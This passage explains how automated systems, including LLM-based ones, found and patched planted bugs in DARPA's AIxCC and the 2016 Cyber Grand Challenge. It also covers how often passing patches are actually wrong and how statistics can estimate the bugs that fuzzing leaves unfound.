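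RoboDuck was built around agents and a running list of suspected bugs. Its makers, Theori (2025), call it the only finalist that could produce a proof of vulnerability (PoV) from start to finish without fuzzing or symbolic execution, although it also ran fuzzers. The suspected bugs came from an LLM and from Infer, a static analyser. To sort them without much computation, RoboDuck used the probability that the LLM assigned to its own answer as a measure of confidence. It used the same list to write patches and to judge bug reports, so it could submit a patch for a bug it had never triggered.

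BugBuster, built by the team 42-b3yond-6ug, is a useful comparison because it was mainly a conventional fuzzing system. It used LLMs to write seeds and patches but had no agent for writing PoVs.

### How DARPA scored the final

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set the following maximum values:

| Submission | Points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 | Crash the program reproducibly through a harness |
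| Patch | 6 | Stop every known crash from at least one bug and pass the functional tests |
| Report assessment | 1 | Judge correctly whether a supplied bug report is genuine |
| Bundle | 7 | Link the PoV, patch and report that belong to one bug |

The value of a PoV or patch fell steadily to half by the deadline. Its full value was multiplied by

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

A bundle earned half the combined value of its PoV and patch, plus up to 3 points for matching them to a supplied report. If any link was wrong, the system lost the bundle's value instead of gaining it.

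DARPA then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier (AM). If r is the share of a system's counted submissions that were accurate,

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Suppose a system has six hours for a challenge. It submits a PoV an hour and a half in, when τ is 0.875, and earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. It submits a patch three hours in, when τ is 0.75, and earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Bundling the two adds half of their combined 6.25 points, or 3.125, for a total of 9.375. If all three submissions are accurate and the system makes no others, r is 1 and it keeps the full total.

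If it had also submitted three patches that fixed nothing, r would have been 0.5, AM 0.9375 and the score 8.8. With nine such patches, r would have been 0.25, AM about 0.68 and the score 6.4. A system that was wrong half the time therefore lost few points, but submitting large numbers of guesses was not worthwhile. Repeated PoVs for the same bug didn't count as inaccurate, and all the teams submitted PoVs as soon as they had them.

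A system could attach a written explanation to a bundle but earned no points for the explanation. As in 2016, DARPA rewarded findings that a referee could test.

Assessing reports was the only task in which a system could score by claiming that a bug did not exist. DARPA sent out 13 reports, of which five were false. Atlantis and Buttercup accepted a report only if it matched a PoV they had already found, so they could never reject one, because failing to find an input that triggers a bug doesn't show that none exists. Matching could also produce errors, and Atlantis accepted two of the false reports. BugBuster relied mainly on an LLM's verdict, without having to prove its rejections, and judged 10 of the 13 reports correctly, more than any other system.

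### What the systems found

Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68% of all the planted bugs, or 80% of those found). These figures don't show whether the patches that passed the tests were good repairs.

DARPA first announced 70 planted bugs, which made the shares 77% and 61%. Some accounts still give those percentages, but DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now corrects the total to 63. In one place it describes the 68% as a share of the bugs identified, but 43 is 68% of the 63 planted.

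No single system came close to 54. The table below uses the figures from Kim and colleagues.

| System | Team | Points | Bugs proved | Accurate submissions | Cloud spending | LLM spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 91% | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 89% | $18,500 | $21,100 |
| RoboDuck | Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 44% | $20,300 | $11,500 |
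| FuzzingBrain | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 54% | $63,200 | $12,200 |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 95% | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 89% | $38,700 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 43% | $7,100 | $700 |

The number of bugs each team proved matches its number of correct PoVs, so it may include bugs that nobody planted. Atlantis proved 43 bugs, so it found at most 68% of the 63 planted ones. BugBuster proved almost as many while spending less than 4% as much on LLMs.

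At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of 59 planted bugs (37%) and patched 15 (25%). By the final, the average time to a patch had fallen from two hours to 45 minutes. The systems and the models had improved, but the two rounds aren't directly comparable because the projects were mostly different and only the semifinal required a system to prove a bug before it could score for a patch. Ordinary fuzzing could have found many of the final's bugs.

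The systems also found real bugs that the organisers had not planted. DARPA announced 18 of these in August 2025, six in C and twelve in Java. The maintainers of one project had independently found and fixed one of the six C bugs. Zhang and colleagues later used the competition database to count 25 in ten projects, and the systems patched 12 of them. Disclosure to the maintainers was still under way when DARPA announced its figure, so the higher count probably reflects further review of what the systems had submitted. Neither count can be turned into a success rate, because nobody knows how many unplanted bugs there were.

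### What it cost

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per competition task. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* gives this as the cost of each success, meaning a PoV, a patch, a report assessment or a bundle, so it is not the cost of searching one project. The seven teams spent $359,000 in the final, or about $970 per system per challenge across 53 challenges.

The $152 figure also seems to come from a generous count of successes. It implies about 2,400, but Zhang and colleagues' figures add up to roughly 430 correct submissions without duplicates. Duplicates may explain much of the gap, since Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 PoVs for a single bug. Dividing the same total cost by 430 gives about $830 per success. That is still within the range companies pay outsiders for reporting bugs, which DARPA puts at hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

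Both figures cover only running costs. According to Trail of Bits (2025), each finalist had received $2 million to refine its system over the preceding year.

DARPA also announced that the systems had "analyzed" more than 54 million lines of code, but the 24 repositories in the scored challenges contain about 9.6 million lines in total. The larger figure evidently counts a project once for each challenge it appeared in. Wireshark, with 4.9 million lines, appeared in seven challenges and so accounts for about 34 million.

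The systems did not describe those lines either. They compiled the projects, fuzzed them through harnesses and had LLMs read selected parts, and a fuzzer can find a bug without describing the code it runs. The line count measures how much code the systems could search.

### What plain fuzzing could have found

To see how much of this result needed LLMs, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer, without an LLM, on every harness that could reach a planted bug. Each of the three runs used 16 processor cores per harness and lasted up to six hours. The fuzzer triggered 34 of the 63 bugs (54%) in at least one run.

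It found 30 of the 40 bugs in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java inputs often have to follow more complex rules, such as those for XML documents, which random changes tend to break. Several of the Java bugs made the program run endlessly or use up its memory, which slows a fuzzer down. The standard seeds for the Java projects were also worse.

The high rate in C is partly due to the organisers' choices. Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks held 21 of the 40 C bugs. The organisers deliberately made most of these bugs easy to trigger, to test patching and the handling of duplicates. The rate therefore does not indicate how many bugs fuzzing would find in C programs generally.

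The experiment also gave the fuzzer an advantage by running it only on harnesses known to lead to a bug. In the contest, a system had to divide its resources among as many as 55 harnesses for one project while working on several projects at once. But more time or better seeds might have raised the total above 34. The fuzzer came from Atlantis, and many members of Team Atlanta worked on the study, though the organisers and members of two other teams did too.

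In the experiment, plain fuzzing missed 29 bugs. Together, the contest systems found 22 of them, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this gain to LLMs. They point to Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, which mostly combined basic fuzzing with LLM components and still found several bugs that plain fuzzing missed. This is reasonable evidence, but running the same systems with the LLMs switched off would be a more direct test, and nobody has done that.

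Many of the 22 required an input in a particular form. One needed a PDF file with an embedded form, and another needed a spreadsheet. In other cases the program decoded or decompressed the input before it reached the vulnerable code, or first checked it against a text pattern. As with the four-byte check in the Driller example, coverage gives a fuzzer little help in meeting these conditions. An LLM can often identify the condition in the source and write a script that produces an input meeting it.

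### Being told where to look

In the delta scans where the organisers had planted a bug, between 163 and 1,407 lines had changed. The smallest change was in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library of 76,000 lines, so the code to inspect first was less than 1/400 of the library.

Of the 22 bugs that the systems found and plain fuzzing did not, 15 came from delta scans. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of strong targeted detection. An LLM could read the change, spot the flaw and work out an input that reached it, even when the path was hard to trace because the program chose at run time which function to call. Atlantis and BugBuster also used conventional directed fuzzing, but this led to no delta-scan bug that systems without it missed. Knowing where to look seems to have helped most when the system could also interpret the code there.

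The figure of 15 out of 22 doesn't show how much the hint helped, because it leaves out the bugs the systems missed. Both the systems and plain fuzzing missed the same seven bugs. Two were in curl, which appeared only in delta scans. The other five seem to have been in one full scan of PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. If so, the systems found 15 of the 17 difficult bugs in delta scans (88%) and 7 of the 12 in full scans (58%).

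This difference suggests that the hint helps, but the numbers are small. All five full-scan misses also involve the same harness, which had problems of its own. In the rest of the full scans, the systems together found every bug that plain fuzzing had missed, and they had twelve hours instead of six. The contest is therefore good evidence that an LLM can produce a working PoV from a short list of changes. Measuring how much the list helps would take a different experiment, in which the same system searches for the same bug with and without the list.

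In every scored challenge, the harnesses also narrowed the search, because a system could ignore any code that no harness reached, even if that code contained dangerous bugs.

### The bugs no system found

All seven systems missed nine of the planted bugs. Plain fuzzing had triggered two of the nine in the laboratory. Of the other seven, two were in curl and five were in PDFBox.

To reach either of the curl bugs, an input had to pass through several cryptographic steps. For one bug, these involved combining and shifting bits, and for the other, AES encryption and Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. An LLM has to get every step right and in the right order, and Zhang and colleagues think that small errors built up. They suggest that tools for checking each step could have helped.

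curl's maintainer, who saw only parts of the planted code, considered the bugs there "rather straight forward" and not deeply hidden. Several were crude mistakes in network protocols that the organisers had invented for the purpose. Yet two of the six planted in curl defeated every system. The two assessments are compatible, because a mistake can be obvious to someone reading the code and still lie behind a calculation that makes it hard to trigger. A contest that demands a PoV counts such a bug as missed even if a system has correctly identified the faulty line.

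The maintainer also suspected that the real difficulty was the number of other possible problems the tools reported. A company had recently sent the curl project more than 600 from one scan. Requiring a PoV separates real crashes from plausible warnings, but it also excludes real bugs that nobody manages to trigger.

The PDFBox harness had six planted bugs, four that made the program run for too long and two that made it run out of memory. Crash reports for these failures look almost alike, so a system that discards duplicates may discard a new bug. An easily triggered bug can also stop the fuzzer from reaching others, because the fuzzer keeps hitting it first. A system could have patched the first bug and kept fuzzing the repaired program, but none tried this.

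Some systems also missed bugs that they should have been able to prove, for more mundane reasons:

- One bug in systemd caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input up to 100 times, but some systems tested theirs once and threw valid PoVs away.
- A bug in the video decoder dav1d needed a sanitizer that detects arithmetic overflow. Several teams included the right one, but only Buttercup handled the bug correctly.
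- Five buffer overflows in shadowsocks sat in the same function and differed only in their line numbers, so some systems treated them as one bug.

These failures are a reason to interpret unsuccessful searches cautiously, since a system that reports nothing may have had the right input and rejected it.

### How stability decided the ranking

Atlantis scored nearly 80% more than Buttercup, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between the teams to whether their systems kept working. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases over six days, and Atlantis scored in every phase. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive at first, but Buttercup stopped making progress after the third phase and RoboDuck after the fourth.

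The most likely cause is a Wireshark challenge in the third phase. Each of its 47 harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes once compiled, and the total of about a terabyte could fill a system's disks and make it fail. The telemetry is too incomplete to confirm this.

Other systems also had faults, and Team Atlanta said that "a single bug can be fatal" in such a contest. The machine that assigned Lacrosse's work ran out of memory, and the system never recovered. A fault in BugBuster's submission code lost it most of its points for patches, so it came sixth despite proving 41 bugs. Artiphishell's LLM budget was set incorrectly, which may partly explain why it spent only $2,900. Even Atlantis failed without warning on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

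LLM spending followed the final ranking closely, with only RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain out of order. A system that stopped running also stopped spending, so this pattern does not establish that spending more on LLMs produced the higher scores.

Buttercup finished second, 8.7 points ahead of RoboDuck. RoboDuck's score was higher before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points to the accuracy multiplier because it had submitted many bad patches on a few challenges.

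The ranking is therefore a poor measure of how well each system found bugs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had worked reliably throughout.

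## Repairing a program without knowing what it should do

A machine can prove that a bug exists with a single input that makes the program fail. A repair is harder to judge, because it has to prevent the failure on every input that triggers the bug and leave the program doing the right thing on all others. A referee can only test a few of these inputs.

The `greet` function, whose 16-byte buffer overflows on a 500-letter name, shows the difficulty. Here are three ways to stop the crash:

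- enlarge the buffer to 1,024 bytes;
- return without a greeting if the name has more than 15 letters;
- greet the visitor by the first 15 letters of the name.

With any of these patches, the program won't crash when a referee reruns it on the 500-letter name. The first patch still allows an overflow on a 2,000-letter name. The other two are safe, and choosing between them requires knowing what the greeting is for. A system can find the bug without knowing that, so gaps in its understanding may only show up when it tries to repair the program.

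### Hardening binaries in 2016

The CGC machines could repair a binary in two ways. A specific fix corrects the faulty code, for example by checking the name's length before copying it. General hardening, which Xandra used, protects the whole program against one kind of attack without locating any bug.

Mechanical Phish also relied on hardening. Team Shellphish had planned specific fixes as well, but never finished them because they were short of people and worried about the downtime from replacing the same program too often.

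One of their protections encrypted return addresses. When a function started, the added code combined its return address with a random number chosen when the program started, then reversed this just before the function returned. An attacker who overflows the buffer in `greet` can still overwrite the address, but the reversal scrambles the attacker's value, so the program crashes instead of jumping to the address the attacker chose. The overflow is still there, and a visitor with a 500-letter name still crashes the program. Under the CGC rules this was a success, because a plain crash did not count as an exploit.

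The added code slowed the program down because it ran on every call to a protected function. A program's availability was the lower of two scores, one for performance and one for whether it still worked. Patches could add up to 5% to running time, 5% to memory use and 20% to file size without penalty, but DARPA did not tell the teams how it would penalise larger increases.

Under the scoring formula, a patch could slow a program only slightly before it lost more points than it saved. Because attacks succeeded in only about 18% of cases, an unpatched program averaged 182 of the 200 points it could earn in a round. A hardened program that resisted every attack earned 200 times its availability, so hardening raised the score only if availability stayed above 0.91, even before counting points lost to downtime.

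Team Shellphish reduced the slowdown by leaving some functions unprotected. They skipped any function that more than five others called, assuming it was a standard utility and unlikely to contain a bug. The organisers had compiled most of the programs without optimisation, so the team also removed unnecessary instructions while adding their protective code. Their patched programs often ran as fast as the originals.

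Hardening could also break a program. If the analysis of a binary missed one of a function's exits, the return address would still be encrypted when the function returned through that exit, and the program would jump to a meaningless address. Mechanical Phish therefore didn't encrypt the return address in functions where it might have missed an exit. This protection required finding every exit from a function, but not working out the function's purpose.

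A specific fix adds perhaps one comparison at one point, so it barely slows the program. But the machine must first find the bug, and each further bug in the same program requires another patch and another round of downtime. Nobody seems to have published figures comparing the two approaches in the final, but hardening could work well. The University of Virginia ranks its own system, Xandra, first of the seven for defence and second for availability.

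Not knowing what a program is meant to do limits how far a machine can harden it. Schmidt, who wrote one of the challenge programs, notes that it contains many integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for its storage and wraps round to a small one. One of these, in the code that allocates memory, was the vulnerability. Most were harmless, and the program needed some of them to pass the organisers' functionality tests, so a machine that blocked every overflow would have broken it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *CROMU 00095* describes a different obstacle, a buffer overflow that bypasses traditional stack protection by reaching control data belonging to another function.

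Functionality tests can also miss behaviour that a patch adds. Team Shellphish put a backdoor in every binary it patched, so that its system, Mechanical Phish, could attack any rival that copied the patch. The team lost points for the backdoor only if it slowed the program down, made it fail a test or let a rival in.

fuzyll (2016), the analyst who calculated what a passive system would have scored, thought the organisers were really after specific fixes, since general protections already existed. In fuzyll's view, a machine shows true understanding of a vulnerability when it produces both a working targeted patch and a proof. The later contest tested that idea much more thoroughly.

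### The repair loop in 2025

In AIxCC, LLMs could edit the source code directly. Zhang and colleagues found that all seven finalists used much the same loop:

1. Find the cause of the crash from the sanitizer's report and the surrounding code. Four systems had a separate component for this step.
2. Write a patch.
3. Rebuild the program.
4. Rerun one or more PoVs to check that the crash has gone.
5. Run the project's own tests, a step that only BugBuster skipped.

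If a check failed, the LLM received the error and tried again. Atlantis ran eight different patching agents and stopped when one produced a patch that passed.

Some systems checked their patches further before submitting them. Most reran a larger set of PoVs, three used an LLM to judge the patch, and Artiphishell fuzzed the repaired program for five minutes. The rules prohibited changes to tests and harnesses, so a system could not pass by weakening the tests. Kim and colleagues explain that DARPA also had people assess the patches after the contest.

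### Patches that pass and are wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the automatic checks miss. They gave all 63 planted bugs to two reference agents: MultiRetrieval (one of Atlantis's eight agents) and Claude Code (Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent). For each bug, each agent received a working PoV and the crash report, and had three runs with up to three patches per run. Two experts then reviewed the patches that built successfully, stopped the PoV from causing a crash, and passed the project's tests.

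| Agent | Bugs with a passing patch | Correct on review | Wrong on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (37.7%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (45.6%) |

By the automatic checks alone, Claude Code repaired 84% of the bugs and MultiRetrieval 90%. The review reduced these figures to 52% and 49%, a gap of two bugs, which is too small to rank the agents. All 46 wrong patches stopped a real PoV, so a PoV and a patch that stops it don't establish the understanding that fuzyll had in mind.

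The review took about a person-week for each agent. Running Claude Code cost $120 and running MultiRetrieval cost $222, so checking the patches properly cost far more than producing them.

The wrong patches failed in several ways:

- Some suppressed the symptom. For the endless loops in PDFBox, agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions instead of correcting the condition that should have ended the loop.
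- Some were incomplete. Another PDFBox bug let an XML document pull in outside files or addresses. An agent tightened the XML parser's settings but left out a critical one.
- Some altered the program's behaviour. In the image library libavif, a patch stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Converting the stored colours to red, green and blue depends on neighbouring pixels, which the patch mishandled.
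- Some introduced a new bug. In systemd, which manages services on Linux, a patch removed a call that freed memory, so the program leaked memory.
- Some lacked knowledge of the subject. A network packet states its own length, and an attacker can make it state a false one. Patches to Wireshark relied on the stated length where they needed the length that the program had verified.

The best contest systems did better than the reference agents. Six of Atlantis's 37 counted patches were wrong (16%), as were five of Buttercup's 24 (21%). These results aren't directly comparable with the reference agents', because the contest systems chose which patches to submit, whereas the reference agents attempted every bug. All 11 of Artiphishell's patches were correct, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to strict filtering and to which challenges it patched. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain had much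 higher error rates, mostly because of bursts of bad patches.

Together the contest systems also repaired 16 bugs that neither reference agent repaired. All the systems and both agents failed to repair seven of the Java bugs, four of which were infinite loops. A program that runs for too long leaves little evidence of where the fault is, and most of the repair loops depended on that evidence.

### Five bugs repaired as one

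The networking tool shadowsocks had five overflows in a function that reads JSON, a common text format for data. Three systems repaired overflows there for which they had no PoV. Two of the three weren't designed to write a patch without one. They had detected the same mistake in several places, and their patches corrected all five instances together.

The systems had no PoV to lead them to the overflows they had not triggered, so this is evidence that they generalised from one instance to others. The case was a favourable one, though, because all five overflows followed one pattern within a single function. Some systems had lost out in the bug count by treating the five as one bug, but treating them that way was more useful for repair.

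RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse were designed to attempt patches without a PoV, usually late in a challenge to limit the damage from mistakes. Such patches could also work on bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 11 patches for unplanted bugs, all in Java, and three of those patches came without a PoV.

### Newer coding agents

The reference agents used an LLM from February 2025. A year later, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the test on the same 63 bugs with ten combinations of newer models and coding tools. The team reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand.

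The best combinations repaired about 45 bugs correctly (71%), compared with 33 for Claude Code a year earlier, but about 20% of their passing patches were wrong. The weakest combination repaired about 36 bugs, and about 40% of its passing patches were wrong. Each combination had only one run, so small differences between them mean little. The earlier agent had three runs at each bug, which suggests the improvement is, if anything, larger than it looks.

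Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches by type, counting some under more than one. The most common fault, with 55 cases, was changing the program's normal behaviour. Several agents correctly added a check for a missing value but then returned early, which skipped work the program still had to do. Thirty-eight patches treated the symptom rather than the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak. The reviewers could not agree on four patches, which shows that even experts with the source code sometimes lack a clear standard for a correct repair.

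The team also gave several agents' passing patches for a bug to another LLM and asked it to choose the best. The selector wasn't told which patches were correct, but it generally matched or beat the best single agent, and three candidates were usually enough. It can't help when every candidate is wrong. Team Atlanta thinks selection works because a clean repair stands out beside one that only suppresses the crash.

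### What would catch a wrong patch

Running more PoVs against the patched program, or fuzzing it, can expose an incomplete fix. Both methods detect crashes, so neither would catch a patch that produced the wrong colours at the edge of an image. The project's own tests would catch it only if one of them checked those colours.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much is caught by stricter checks. One example comes from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler should pack a call's arguments into a list if there are 15 or more, but because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list, and crashed.

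The developers corrected the number in the compiler. A coding agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the value was a list. This stopped the PoV, but similar calls elsewhere still read invalid memory. If the first argument happened to be a list, the check passed and the program carried on with the wrong arguments, so the error could now produce a wrong answer without any warning.

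PatchBench contains 213 bugs in C and C++ programs, all chosen because the correct repair lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent can't find the right place just by following the report. Shen and colleagues had found that about a quarter of agents' patches on an existing benchmark closely resembled the developers' published fixes. They interpret this as memorisation, though some agents may have reached the same repair independently. For PatchBench, they therefore moved old bugs into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code.

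For each bug, Shen and colleagues prepared a correct reference patch by hand. They used fuzzing to generate related inputs that triggered the same bug and ordinary inputs that did not. A bug counted as solved only if the patched program no longer crashed on any of the crashing inputs, gave the same output as the reference version on the ordinary ones, and passed the project's tests. The table shows five of the 11 agents they tested. The three contest systems ran on 2026 models.

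| Agent | Stopped the original PoV | Stopped all the crashing inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Testing patches with extra crashing inputs lowered the success rate of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by 15.5 percentage points, and checking the program's behaviour lowered it by another 22.5. The extra inputs therefore caught only about 41% of the bad patches that had passed the test with the original input. There were 67 bugs that none of the 11 agents solved, and raising the spending limit fivefold barely helped.

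These rates are lower than Team Atlanta's partly because Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose causes are hard to locate. *Prism* (2026), a study of another of Atlantis's patching agents, also found such bugs harder to fix. The agent fixed 77 of 92 AIxCC bugs overall, but only 13 of the 21 that had to be repaired in code outside the crash report. PatchBench's checks are also imperfect. It fuzzed for only 20 minutes per bug, so a faulty patch could pass. A reasonable repair could also fail if it changed the program's output on an ordinary input.

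The checks on behaviour also needed a correct version of the program for comparison, but a maintainer with a new bug has only the faulty version. Comparing the patched program with the original on ordinary inputs could catch the wrong colours in libavif, provided the original displayed those images correctly. In mruby, the same comparison could count against a correct patch, because the original sometimes gave wrong answers without crashing and the patch would have to change them. Deciding what a repair should change requires a specification or someone who knows what the program is supposed to do.

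## Estimating what a search has left unfound

Once a system has repaired every bug it found, it can search the program again. If the new search finds nothing, the program may have no bugs left that the system could trigger, or it may have many that take longer to find. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) asks what use a fuzzing campaign is when it exposes no vulnerabilities. He cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that, however long such a campaign runs, it gives no confidence that the program has no vulnerabilities.

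Later work is less pessimistic, because a search produces more evidence than just a list of bugs. Researchers can count the planted bugs it missed, check how often the program was still doing something new near the end of the search, or compare its findings with another searcher's. Each method estimates what remains but relies on assumptions that real searches often break.

### Recall on planted bugs

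Recall is the share of the known bugs that a search finds:

recall = planted bugs found / planted bugs present

The seven AIxCC finalists together found 54 of 63 planted bugs, a recall of 86%. They also found 25 natural bugs, which nobody had planted. If their recall was the same for both kinds, the projects contained about 29 natural bugs within the systems' reach (25 / 0.86), and about four remain unfound.

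Chance alone makes that figure uncertain. If the 63 bugs were independent trials, the result would be compatible with a true recall of about 75% to 92%, which gives between 27 and 33 natural bugs. But the trials weren't independent, since five of the nine misses involved a single PDFBox harness.

A more serious problem is that the planted bugs differed from the natural ones. In the lists given by Zhang and colleagues, four of the ten natural C bugs were signed integer overflows, in which a calculation gives a number too large for its type, but only two of the 40 planted C bugs involved an integer overflow. At least ten of the 15 natural Java bugs made a program run out of memory or stack space. The planted Java bugs were more varied, and included endless loops and ways to reach files outside the folder a program should use. The comparison also leaves out the natural bugs that no system found,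 which may differ from both groups.

Planted bugs would have to match real ones in the route to the bug as well as in the type of mistake, because recall depends on both. The organisers planted three very similar bugs in curl, each of which made the program use an empty memory address while handling an invented protocol. The systems found one and missed the two that lay behind cryptographic steps. According to *AIxCC curl details*, the general idea had been to reinsert flaws from a project's own past, but the organisers didn't do this for curl. Old flaws would have had realistic routes, but a language model might have remembered them.

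Natural bugs also differ from planted ones because earlier searches have already removed many that were easy to find. Suppose a project starts with 100 bugs, and developers fix the 75 that years of fuzzing find. (Plain fuzzing found 75% of the planted C bugs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.) Another fuzzer of the same kind may still find 75% of newly planted bugs, but it will find almost none of the remaining 25, because they are the ones that this kind of fuzzer misses.

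The counts of planted and natural bugs found are only loosely connected. In the semifinal, recall on planted bugs was 37%, and Carney reports only one natural bug. In the final, recall a little more than doubled, while the number of natural bugs rose to 18 by DARPA's first count. The final covered many more projects, which probably contained more natural bugs to find.

Low recall is easier to interpret than high recall. A search that misses many planted bugs can't support a claim that a program is free of bugs. High recall supports that claim only for bugs that resemble the planted ones in type, route and history.

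### Behaviours seen only once

Böhme's approach needs no planted bugs. It borrows from ecology, where researchers who sample insects in a rain forest never catch every species but can estimate how much they have missed. Böhme treats each test input as a specimen and assigns it to a species by something the fuzzer can detect, such as the path the input takes through the program or the memory error that a sanitizer reports.

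The estimate uses only the number of inputs, n, and the number of species that appeared exactly once, f₁:

chance that the next input belongs to a new species ≈ f₁ / n

This is the Good-Turing estimate. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, takes the formula from a 1953 paper by Good.

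An input in the campaign would have been new to a fuzzer that had run all the others if no other input belonged to its species. This is true of f₁ of the n inputs. If the next input resembles the earlier ones, its chance of being new is therefore about f₁/n.

Suppose a fuzzer has run ten million inputs and seen 12 behaviours exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is 12 / 10,000,000, or 1.2 in a million. If no input has exposed an error so far, the first error will be a new behaviour. The chance of an error on the next input, called the residual risk, therefore can't exceed the chance of a new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on this risk.

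The bound holds only if a failure counts as a new species. A 500-letter name overflows the buffer in the `greet` function, but until the overflow the program runs the same lines as it does for a short name. A fuzzer that recorded only which lines ran could therefore fail to count the overflow as a new species.

A small risk per input can add up to a large risk per day. At 10,000 inputs a second, a chance of 1.2 in a million per input means a new behaviour about every 83 seconds, at least at first. Böhme imagines a client who wants the chance of finding a vulnerability to be at most one in 100 million per input. He reports that OSS-Fuzz was then running about ten trillion inputs a day on more than 50 projects, an average of up to 200 billion each. At that rate, a program that only just met the client's standard could fail 2,000 times a day, though every failure might come from the same bug.

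Ecologists also estimate how many species they have not seen. A common formula, due to Anne Chao, gives an estimate of at least f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Applied to a fuzzer that has seen 12 program behaviours once and six twice, the formula gives at least 12 unseen behaviours. Such an estimate helps when a fuzzer has covered 60% of a program's branches and nobody knows whether the rest are hard to reach or impossible to reach.

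All these figures describe the program as one particular fuzzer samples it. In the program that runs its vulnerable code only if four input bytes encode the number 19,114,957, ten million random inputs will probably all take the path for a wrong number. No behaviour will then have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is zero. The true chance is one in 4.3 billion, so the estimate is nearly right for this fuzzer. But it does not account for an attacker who reads the number in the code and types it in.

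### Fuzzers that build on what they find

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that a fuzzer draws every input in the same way. Coverage-guided fuzzers don't, because they build on their earlier inputs. Böhme tested the method on AFL anyway, fuzzing six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They found that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't learn "systematically and substantially" understate the remaining risk when applied to greybox (coverage-guided) fuzzers. An engineer who relied on such an estimator might have to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety it had indicated.

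Böhme and his co-authors call the cause adaptive bias, which means that the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. This happens in the four-byte check if the program compares one byte at a time and the fuzzer makes each new input by changing one byte of a saved one. While all four bytes are wrong, no single change can reach the vulnerable code, so the chance is zero. Once the fuzzer has saved an input with three correct bytes, each try based on it has a 1 in 1,024 chance. An estimate based on the whole campaign includes the early inputs, although only the later ones resemble what the fuzzer will do next. The paper proposes two new classes of estimator that account for this bias.

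The estimate can also err in the other direction, depending on what the fuzzer counts. Suppose the 12 behaviours seen once are 12 blocks of code in the same function, and a single input ran all of them. Only one of the ten million inputs ran code that no other input did, so the chance that the next input runs new code is about 0.1 in a million. Dividing 12 by ten million instead gives the expected number of new blocks per input, which is 12 times higher. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses this problem, which arises because much of a program's code runs only when other code does. A team that ignores it may keep running a campaign that has little left to find.

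Many teams need to know when to stop a fuzzing campaign. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule that ends a campaign when its rate of progress falls below a threshold, such as ten new branches every 15 minutes, and tests how well that rate can be predicted in advance. Such a rule identifies when a particular fuzzer is no longer worth running, but the program may still have bugs that a different searcher would find quickly.

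### Comparing two searchers

Capture-recapture uses a second searcher to check the first. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. For bugs, let a and b be the numbers that two searchers find and m the number that both find. The estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m

Suppose one searcher finds 40 bugs, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The first searcher found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the bugs, the first searcher found about 80% of the total, so the total is about 40 / 0.8 = 50. Together the searchers found 46, so about four remain.

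The calculation fails if both searchers have trouble with the same bugs. The program could have 100 bugs, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 lie behind an encrypted message that neither searcher can produce. The two lists would be the same as if only the 50 easy bugs existed, so the estimate would still be 50.

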